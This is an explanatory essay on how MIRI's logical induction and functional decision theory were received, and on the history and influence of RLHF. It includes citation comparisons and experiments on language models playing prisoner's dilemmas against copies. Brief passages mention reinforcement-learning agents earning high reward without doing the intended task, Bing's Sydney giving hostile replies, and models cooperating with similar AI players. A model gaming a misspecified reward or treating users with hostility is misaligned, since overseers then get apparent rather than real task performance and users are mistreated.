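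David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, gave the most searching response. He wanted to know what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, and he expected little help from the paper. He thought the reason was often an analogy with something already proved. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan, who said that experts had not agreed on whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston placed it inside a broader conjecture and found evidence for other parts of that conjecture. Most of them then came to believe the Poincaré conjecture, although none of the new evidence bore on it directly.

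Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does pick up analogies of a certain kind. If an efficient program can list two series of statements, and matching statements are usually both true or both false, the inductor's prices for them will come to reflect this. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many real analogies could be written out as matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but argued that if mathematicians have some repeatable procedure for making good guesses, an efficient trader can presumably use it too, and the market's prices must become at least as accurate as those guesses.

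That argument is probably right about the long run, but it leaves Corfield's question unanswered. It shows that a logical inductor would eventually match a good procedure, but not what the procedure is or when that would happen. Yuan thought that how people actually use analogies is a matter for cognitive science, and that the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

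The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016) also praised the paper, which is about 130 pages long. In the post *Stuff That's Happened*, he called it sophisticated and hoped it would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists, AI researchers and economists. The post covered several other subjects, including the American presidential election, and only two of the first 25 comments discussed logical induction.

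One of those comments, by Matt Leifer, rejected the problem itself. He reads the Dutch book argument as ruling out only bets that a person *believes* are certain to lose. On this reading, a mathematician who has not proved the Riemann hypothesis can bet on it at any odds without being irrational, so rationality doesn't require logical omniscience. The other comment, by a reader called Corey, replied that people working on provably safe AI need probabilities for statements in a formal system, and that arguments for probability theory that don't involve betting have the same difficulty.

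Leifer's reading removes the contradiction but gives very little guidance. Someone who put a 90% probability on each distant digit of pi being a 7 would break no rule until she noticed that the digits can't all be 7s. Under the logical induction criterion, her probabilities are flawed even before she notices, because a simple trader could profit from them forever. Leifer accepted that the paper identifies conditions under which people should reason inductively about mathematics, so he disagreed partly about what the result is for.

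A 15-page version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared in *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science*, a series of conference and workshop papers. Because the title changed, some databases may split the work's citations between two records. A discussion session at the University of Cambridge introduced the algorithm to students and researchers there. The same series later published *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and two co-authors, 2023), on the closely related subject of how a reasoner with limited resources can be rational and learn from experience. The idea therefore reached researchers outside MIRI, but mainly those already working on the theory of rationality.

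### Comparing the citations

The transformer paper is the seventh most-cited paper of the century, according to *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists among the most*, a University of Toronto news item about an analysis in *Nature*. That analysis, *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025), identified the 25 most-cited papers published since 2000.

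A 2016 paper by four Microsoft researchers on deep residual learning, a way to train neural networks with many layers, tops the list. Its citation count ranges from 103,756 to 254,074 depending on the database, according to Slashdot's summary of the analysis, *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*. The highest count is about 2.4 times the lowest, so comparing two papers using counts from different databases could more than double the gap between them or hide more than half of it.

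Most of the papers on the list describe methods or software. Exceptions include the 2004 graphene paper, which later won its authors a Nobel Prize and which Zhang Yuehong (2025) mentions in a Chinese translation of the article. But scientists generally cite the tools they use more often than the discoveries they admire. Slashdot notes that mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing and gravitational waves are missing from the list, while four of the top ten papers are about AI. If the detection of gravitational waves is cited less than a method for training neural networks, then even a very good theorem about ideal reasoners has little chance of being cited as often.

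Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote two of the other papers on the list, told *Nature* that AI papers have an advantage because many fields draw on them and the technology is advancing quickly. Field normalisation is meant to correct for such advantages.

*Nature*'s list does not include logical induction, so this example uses assumed counts to show how much difference the correction could make. Suppose the transformer paper has 100,000 citations, slightly below the lowest count given for the list's top paper, and logical induction has 200, which would be exceptional by Garfield's figures. The raw gap is then 500 to 1. The table shows the corrected gap under different assumptions about the two fields.

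| How the fields compare | Transformer field's average ÷ logical induction field's average | Gap after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers count as computer science | 1 | 500 to 1 |
| The fields differ about as much as cell biology and mathematics | 10 | 50 to 1 |
| The fields differ enough to remove the gap | 500 | 1 to 1 |

The first row is a realistic possibility, since the preprint server hosting the short version of *Logical Induction* files it under logic in computer science. The second favors the theory paper, because ten to one is among the larger differences in average citations between whole fields. The third is hard to believe, because if the average paper in logic had 2 citations, the average paper on neural networks would need 1,000.

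The assumed count of 200 citations may be wrong, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even with the tenfold correction, the logical induction paper would need 10,000 citations to match a transformer paper with 100,000. Normalisation could therefore remove most of the absolute gap and still leave the transformer paper tens of times ahead.

"Logical Induction" would compare better with the transformer paper if each were ranked within its own field. If it were the fifth most-cited of 1,000 papers on similar questions, it would be in the top 0.5% of its field, and the transformer paper could rank only slightly higher in its own. But this ranking doesn't account for how many people work in each field, and much of the difference in attention comes from the far larger number of people who can use a transformer.

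## Functional decision theory among philosophers and AI researchers

Philosophers had been debating rational choice for decades when researchers at MIRI proposed functional decision theory (FDT), so it had a ready audience of specialists, which logical induction mostly lacked. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented FDT as a replacement for the two leading theories of rational choice. One philosophy journal rejected the paper, and a prestigious one published a related paper three years later. Few AI researchers took up the idea.

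### Newcomb's problem

The debate centres on a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B after predicting that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty otherwise.

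Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it is full:

box B only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to consider only what her action causes. The predictor has gone, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that it is already full, then

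box B only: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever p is. But the predictor will almost always have foreseen this reasoning, so a causal decision theorist usually leaves with $1,000 and an evidential one with $1,000,000. With these amounts, EDT favours taking one box even if the predictor is right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time.

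Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. They point to the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which cancer is caused by a lesion and not by smoking. The lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under a simple version of EDT, she shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. This seems foolish, since smoking can't change whether she has it. Some defenders of EDT answer that she would already know about her craving, so smoking would give her no further evidence.

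### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both calculators give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if she were fixing the output of the function that she and the model both compute. If the output is "one box", the model will have given the same answer, so box B is probably full. The lesion does not compute her decision, so she ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer and smokes.

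FDT departs from both rivals in a case based on Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, paying causes her no benefit and is bad news about her bank balance, so CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. If she knows that she will reason this way, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. Assuming that the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, the expected losses are

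an agent who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

an agent who would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

The FDT agent pays, even after she has arrived, because the driver's judgement depended on the same decision function.

| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her action and everything correlated with it | Takes one box | Refrains | Keeps the money |
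| CDT | Her action and its effects | Takes both boxes | Smokes | Keeps the money |
| FDT | The output of her decision function and everything that depends on it | Takes one box | Smokes | Pays |

An evidential decision theorist can still choose badly even when she knows about her own cravings. Suppose an honest and perfect predictor finds out whether her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse. Under EDT, she should pay when she gets the letter, since paying would show that she has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether she has them, and anyone who can predict her can collect money from her whenever her house is free of termites. Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse.

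To compare her options under FDT, an agent has to imagine that her decision function gives a different output and work out what else would be different. But if the function outputs "one box" for some input, that is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is, so a different output is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT.

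### From preprint to journal

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already gone through one round and still had serious problems. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear and poorly situated in the existing literature, and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments. He denied that the authors' position outside academia had counted against them, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

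*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, which philosophers had once voted the second best journal in their field, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). The title comes from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. The story is a standard problem for CDT, which tells the man to flee whenever he expects to stay and to stay whenever he expects to flee. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a man following CDT would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, although tossing it would give him an even chance of escaping a Death who can predict everything else. An FDT agent would accept that Death will be wherever she goes, so she would stay in Damascus and save the cost of the trip.

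Publication did not bring the theory into the mainstream of philosophy. The citation total of James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), a standard work on the rival view, would be a poor benchmark for FDT. By 2026 the book had been out for 27 years and the preprint for nine, so the book would have three times as many citations even if both had gained them at the same steady rate. Citations of FDT are also split between the preprint and the journal article, which have different titles and only one author in common.

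Philosophers can cite Joyce's book for its representation theorem whichever decision theory they prefer, whereas people cite the FDT paper mainly when they discuss the theory itself. Joyce's theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares cite it and claim that it also covers their own theory. MIRI's decision theory reached some computer scientists early, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) cites several MIRI reports alongside Joyce. Later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) used causal diagrams to model Newcomb's problem and related problems.

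Academic philosophers had also proposed theories related to FDT, which makes it harder to blame FDT's reception on MIRI's outsider status. A later post by Schwarz cites Wolfgang Spohn's paper on why causal decision theorists should take one box, and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory. Schwarz had complained in his referee report that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to mention Fisher's proposal or a similar one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, so readers who already knew that work had to find out for themselves what was new in FDT.

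### When two things compute the same function

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) published the best-known criticism, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, on the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that many people in that community took FDT very seriously but academic decision theorists did not, and he set out to explain why.

One of MacAskill's arguments compares two calculators. The second, from a foreign country, prints a minus sign exactly when the first does not. It computes a different function if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if the sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct. If so, there is no fact about whether the predictor's model computes the agent's function, and FDT gives no definite advice.

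He also points out that most predictors wouldn't need such a model. If Scots tended to take one box and English people tended to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone came from. This correlation is merely statistical, like the one in the lesion case, so under FDT the agent should apparently take both boxes, even though taking one box in Newcomb's problem was supposed to be a reason for adopting the theory.

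Abram Demski of MIRI suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this result and take both boxes when the predictor only knows the agent's nationality. MacAskill replied that the case for taking one box had never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski also argued that the rival theories have trouble with agents that are programs. EDT, for example, has trouble with a program that can prove too much about its own actions. He described FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, left vague partly on purpose. These replies show that other theories share the problem, but it damages FDT more, because everything FDT adds to CDT depends on knowing which things compute the same function. Identical copies of a program cause the least trouble, since any description that fits one also fits the other.

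Schwarz objects to the impossible suppositions themselves. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent who supposes that her function gives an output it doesn't give can conclude that box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That comparison fits an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do, but it doesn't settle which other facts she should suppose to be different along with her output, and her decision depends on which ones she changes. Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, that she is the kind of agent who takes one box.

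### A bomb, a blackmailer and a miserable father

In MacAskill's most vivid case, an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she chooses that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, would put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and she left a note saying that she had done so. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent will never meet another predictor. According to MacAskill, an agent following FDT should take the left box and burn, since if her decision function had output "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have placed the bomb. He thinks that under any acceptable theory, an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the better one.

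Demski defends the choice by looking at the whole set-up, including the process that put the agent in front of the bomb. Suppose that the predictor's simulation of the agent also saw a bomb and a note. Before the prediction, an agent could compare two rules:

always take left: a 1 in 10^24 chance of burning to death

always take right: a near-certain cost of $100

The first rule is better unless she values her life at more than $10^26 ($100 × 10^24). Most people would choose it in advance and break it on seeing the bomb. Demski holds that the advance calculation is right because it uses the probabilities that define the problem, while MacAskill holds that the agent should use what she now knows. Neither has shown that the other's starting point is mistaken, but a theory that requires a person to burn herself to death to save $100 needs a very strong argument.

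Schwarz gives a milder version in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He says that once the blackmail has happened, it is insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He admits he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have a child, although having one would make him miserable. The man believes that his own father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not having children were the right choice under FDT, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. Under FDT he should therefore have the child, which leaves him with a worse life than a causal decision theorist would have. A reader replied that if sons always chose as their fathers did, the story would need an endless line of miserable ancestors, and that if the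 match were only likely, following FDT would still improve the man's chance of existing. Schwarz answered that he had meant the second version and could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents did better there.

### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mostly by arguing that agents who follow it tend to end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison: among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, while FDT looks better when the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but he would rather build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people. In a prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theorists will stay silent if each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own.

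MacAskill similarly distinguishes between which act is right and which decision-making habits are good to have. In his view, a causal decision theorist can say that betraying a partner is the right act and also that it is better to be someone who doesn't betray partners. He adds that the best habits depend on the world. His example is a world that burns FDT's followers at the stake, where a parent would want her daughter to follow a different decision theory.

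Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory (FDT) seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory she follows. They could not define fairness precisely. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent, the punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always loses.

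Demski offers a more exact standard, which is to choose the policy with the highest expected value given what the agent believed before learning anything about her situation. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what the agent learns, so "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy from the start. This answers the objection and clarifies the standard, but a causal decision theorist still has no reason to adopt it, because taking the left box in the bomb case scores highly by that standard.

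The debate has changed little since then. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that the theory is too vague to give real recommendations, and that the ones it supposedly gives are extremely implausible. It refers readers to MacAskill and Schwarz for more.

### Copies and predictors in AI

Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems often, because anyone with a program can copy it, whereas a person rarely meets her exact double. Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two copies of a CDT agent both defect because neither can affect what the other does, so they get $1,000 each. Two copies of an FDT agent both cooperate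 and get $1,000,000 each.

Programmers also predict how their systems will behave and act on those predictions, which puts the systems in the position of the agent in front of the boxes. A program that can read another program's code is in a position similar to the predictor's. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent using CDT would, if it could rewrite itself, stop using CDT for future problems of this kind. That would matter to anyone who wants to know how a self-modifying AI will behave later.

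Most AI researchers had little practical use for functional decision theory in 2017. It agrees with causal and evidential decision theory whenever an action is correlated only with the things it causes, as is the case for an ordinary program that recommends films or plays chess against a stranger. For researchers who did face a Newcomb-like problem, the paper gave no method for finding out which parts of the world depend on a program's output, which Yudkowsky and Soares list as the chief open question. People who train neural networks also don't normally write a decision theory into them.

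*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) described CDT as the standard in computer science and tried to make FDT more concrete by having it compete with the other theories in a simulated population. Topper published his code and reported that FDT did well in several classic games. But the programmer of a simulation can decide which agents count as running the same function, so FDT's success there doesn't solve the problem that MacAskill raised.

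### Tests on language models

Language models have made the question easier to study, because many AI agents now run on the same few models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each model made ten decisions at each similarity level.

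When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten decisions, but its cooperation fell to none as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

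Most of the models' written reasoning cited their own gain and very little of it cited the common good, so kindness probably doesn't explain the cooperation. Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour with a number b, the probability that the other player will switch strategies if the first one does. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5. A cooperating player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too with probability b, so cooperation is stable if

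3 ≥ 1 × b + 5 × (1 − b), or b ≥ 0.5

At b = 0 this is ordinary game theory, in which each player treats the other's choice as fixed. At b = 1 it is the reasoning EDT recommends to exact copies playing each other. FDT would give copies the same advice in this game, so the experiment can't show which of the two theories a model's choices resemble.

The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter under either theory. Three cooperated to some extent when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that Kundu and colleagues had based on random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the instructions described the same relationship in terms of differences. These results suggest that the models had learned a pattern of argument about similar players but did not apply it consistently.

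Other researchers have asked models directly about Newcomb-like problems. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models favour EDT more, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Emery Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. She thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them and differ in substance on only two. On one of the 13, which resembles the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both theories favour smoking once the agent knows her own cravings.

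She left out another 16 questions because they tested something besides the model's preferred theory. One asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counted as favoring CDT, but a model could easily think the warning unnecessary without preferring either theory. A model's stated opinion may also repeat arguments from its training data, which could well include years of online debate about Newcomb's problem.

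Kundu and colleagues say in their introduction that people have often regarded this kind of reasoning as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to humans, but argue that it suits AI agents much better. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar case in 2017. Kundu and colleagues' introduction mentions FDT in a footnote, but the equilibrium the paper defines draws on EDT and an older idea from economics.

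## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that became a product method

Concern about advanced AI led researchers to develop logical induction and functional decision theory, which AI companies had little use for. The same concern partly motivated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but companies now use RLHF to prepare their language models for customers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated it on simulated robots and video games in June 2017. OpenAI applied it to the language model GPT-3 in a March 2022 paper and then to ChatGPT, which it released that November.

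### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more. A programmer has to write the formula for the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. If the formula only roughly matches the task, the agent can earn a high reward without doing what the programmer wants.

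In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues connected the difficulty of specifying goals for reinforcement learning systems to fears that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values. They also expected a solution to make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks, so safety was not their only motive.

Their solution was to have the agent learn the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict her choices. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The agent's new behaviour supplies more clips to compare, and the process repeats.

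The reward model turns predicted rewards into a predicted choice with the formula

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are 2 and 1, it is about 73%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model, and Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

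Training reduces a penalty of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if she prefers clip 1 and 1.31 if she prefers clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more. Because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that she answers at random. This changes the predicted probability to 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never goes above 95%.

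The method needs little human time because the trained reward model can score far more behaviour than a person could watch. Contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons used for the simulated robots would take about 35 to 60 minutes. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The conference abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives the figure as about 0.1%.

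Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a correct reward. They hid the reward from the agent and measured afterwards how much of it the agent had earned. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks. On some of them, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the real reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress. The researchers also used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward.

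### From backflips to GPT-3

The move to language was slow. Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, before OpenAI had adopted the transformer, and the results were not good enough to justify a larger attempt. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Researchers later used the method to train models to summarise text.

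*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages rather than to do what a user asks. The project belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper, also co-wrote this one. Most of the data came from requests customers made while trying out OpenAI's models, such as one for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

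Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

| Step | What people provided | What the model learned | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Examples of good answers | To imitate the examples | About 13,000 |
| Reward model | Rankings of several answers to a prompt | To predict which answer people prefer | 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing new | To write answers with a high predicted reward | 31,000 |

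The contractors preferred answers from the smallest of the resulting InstructGPT models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A product that people liked better could therefore run on a network less than a hundredth of the size. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task, so prompting closed part of the gap without further training.

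InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21% compared with 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but it was not measurably less biased. Its scores fell on some standard language tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced the drop by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

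These results concern a model that is now obsolete, but developers still train on preferences in 2026. Many use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Other AI models can supply some of the comparisons. In mathematics and programming, developers can use software to check answers and base the reward on the result. Human preferences are therefore most useful for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which are harder for software to check.

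### When researchers took notice

The one-author dataset of 323 events in AI safety history comes with yearly counts of preprints on each topic. The RLHF search also covered reward models, DPO and preference optimisation. A separate search covered AI safety preprints of all kinds and counted each paper once.

| Year | RLHF and related methods | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
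| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of the 43 preprints from that year came before it. The number rose more than sixfold in 2023 and almost fourfold in 2024. InstructGPT alone had no comparable effect, although the paper came out almost nine months before ChatGPT and described the method in detail. Some of the 2023 preprints must have begun as responses to InstructGPT, since research takes months to write up. Researchers outside the large companies also gained access to much better downloadable models in 2023, which made the method easier for them to try.

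The dataset's author warns that keyword counts are only a rough proxy for attention. A phrase often becomes common years after the work it describes, and the 2017 paper has "human preferences" in its title, so a search for RLHF would miss some early work. The author also widened the searches over time, which inflated the counts, and advises readers to trust the shape of a curve more than its height. These problems would not easily explain the difference in growth between 2021 and 2025, when the number of RLHF preprints increased 71-fold and the number of AI safety preprints 11-fold. Many of the RLHF papers treat it as an ordinary engineering method and may not mention safety.

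Citations also show that both papers are now famous, though they are weaker evidence of when this happened. In March 2026 the website Paper Digest, which uses citations in papers and patents, ranked the paper by Christiano and colleagues 15th among those from NeurIPS 2017, the conference where the transformer paper also appeared. For the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, one website listed 19,484 citations in May 2026, while another had listed 4,260 in April. The difference is too large to come from a month of new citations, so the two sites must be counting different sets of papers. Even the lower number is exceptional by the standard of Garfield's data.

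A safety motive clearly didn't prevent researchers from taking up RLHF. But RLHF differed from foundational research in both its usefulness and how easily it could be tested. Christiano and colleagues could compare an agent's score with the true one, and Ouyang and colleagues could count how often people preferred an answer. Foundational research has no comparable test yet. RLHF researchers also worked at companies that could pay for contractors and large models, which probably explains why the dataset lists no individual grants for reward modelling.

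The years before ChatGPT help separate the effects of usefulness and testability on a method's popularity. RLHF was already testable in 2017, yet the search found only 25 preprints in 2021. Testability was apparently not enough to make a method popular, although this is less certain because the search lacked early keywords. The case doesn't show whether a method that is useful but hard to test would become popular.

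### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

The same success led some people in AI safety to regard RLHF as a mistake. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. That month Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his RLHF work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that it had sped up AI only slightly and that later alignment research needed it.

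In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic added that nobody had independently built a similar system in the year and a half after GPT-3, since the only other group with one, at Anthropic, consisted largely of former OpenAI staff. On this view, safety researchers had removed an obstacle to selling AI that others might have left in place for some time.

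RLHF had an indirect capability externality. It made GPT-3 easier to use, which brought in customers and investors, whose money could then pay for more capable models. It did not make GPT-3 more capable in the sense that Hendrycks and Mazeika measure, since InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests.

#### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

Christiano thought that imitating good examples, as in the first step of InstructGPT's training, worked nearly as well as RLHF. He compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had learned from answers that reviewers rated highly, with text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, and saw real but modest differences. But other commenters pointed out that OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, including the data.

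Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest a larger effect. InstructGPT beat their supervised model, which had only the first step of training, in about 73% of comparisons, and it beat GPT-3 in 85%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates correspond to reward differences of 1.0 and 1.7. If the two figures are comparable, the preference steps produced more than half of the total improvement. This calculation is rough, and the contractors who judged the answers had also helped train the reward model. However, contractors who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

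Average preferences can also miss how often a chatbot embarrasses the company behind it, which is what matters most to the company. The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. According to an outside guess, Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. A commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, did not. Since the claim about Sydney's training was a guess, the example is weak evidence.

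ChatGPT differed from the original GPT-3 in more than RLHF, which the critic wrongly treated as almost the only change. It was free, anyone could use it through a simple chat window, and its underlying model was better. Christiano thought these differences mattered much more than RLHF, and the small response to the InstructGPT paper fits his view. Still, a free chat window would have attracted less lasting interest if the answers had been poor or offensive. RLHF was probably an important reason for ChatGPT's success, but not the main one.

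#### How much time did it save?

The $10 billion estimate became less controversial once the two sides agreed on what to count. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies. ChatGPT's share would then be 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Another commenter thought the total was much too high, because $50 billion at a single company would pay for about 55,000 extra people and their equipment.

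They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had brought forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

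Christiano's estimate was far smaller. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those four years, or "a few days" in total. He called these figures wild guesses, and he was judging his own career. Nobody has a good way to check either side's numbers, because that would require knowing what investors would have done without ChatGPT.

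#### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano was certain that others would eventually have developed RLHF. He thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found it or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company, so he was poor evidence of what others would have done.
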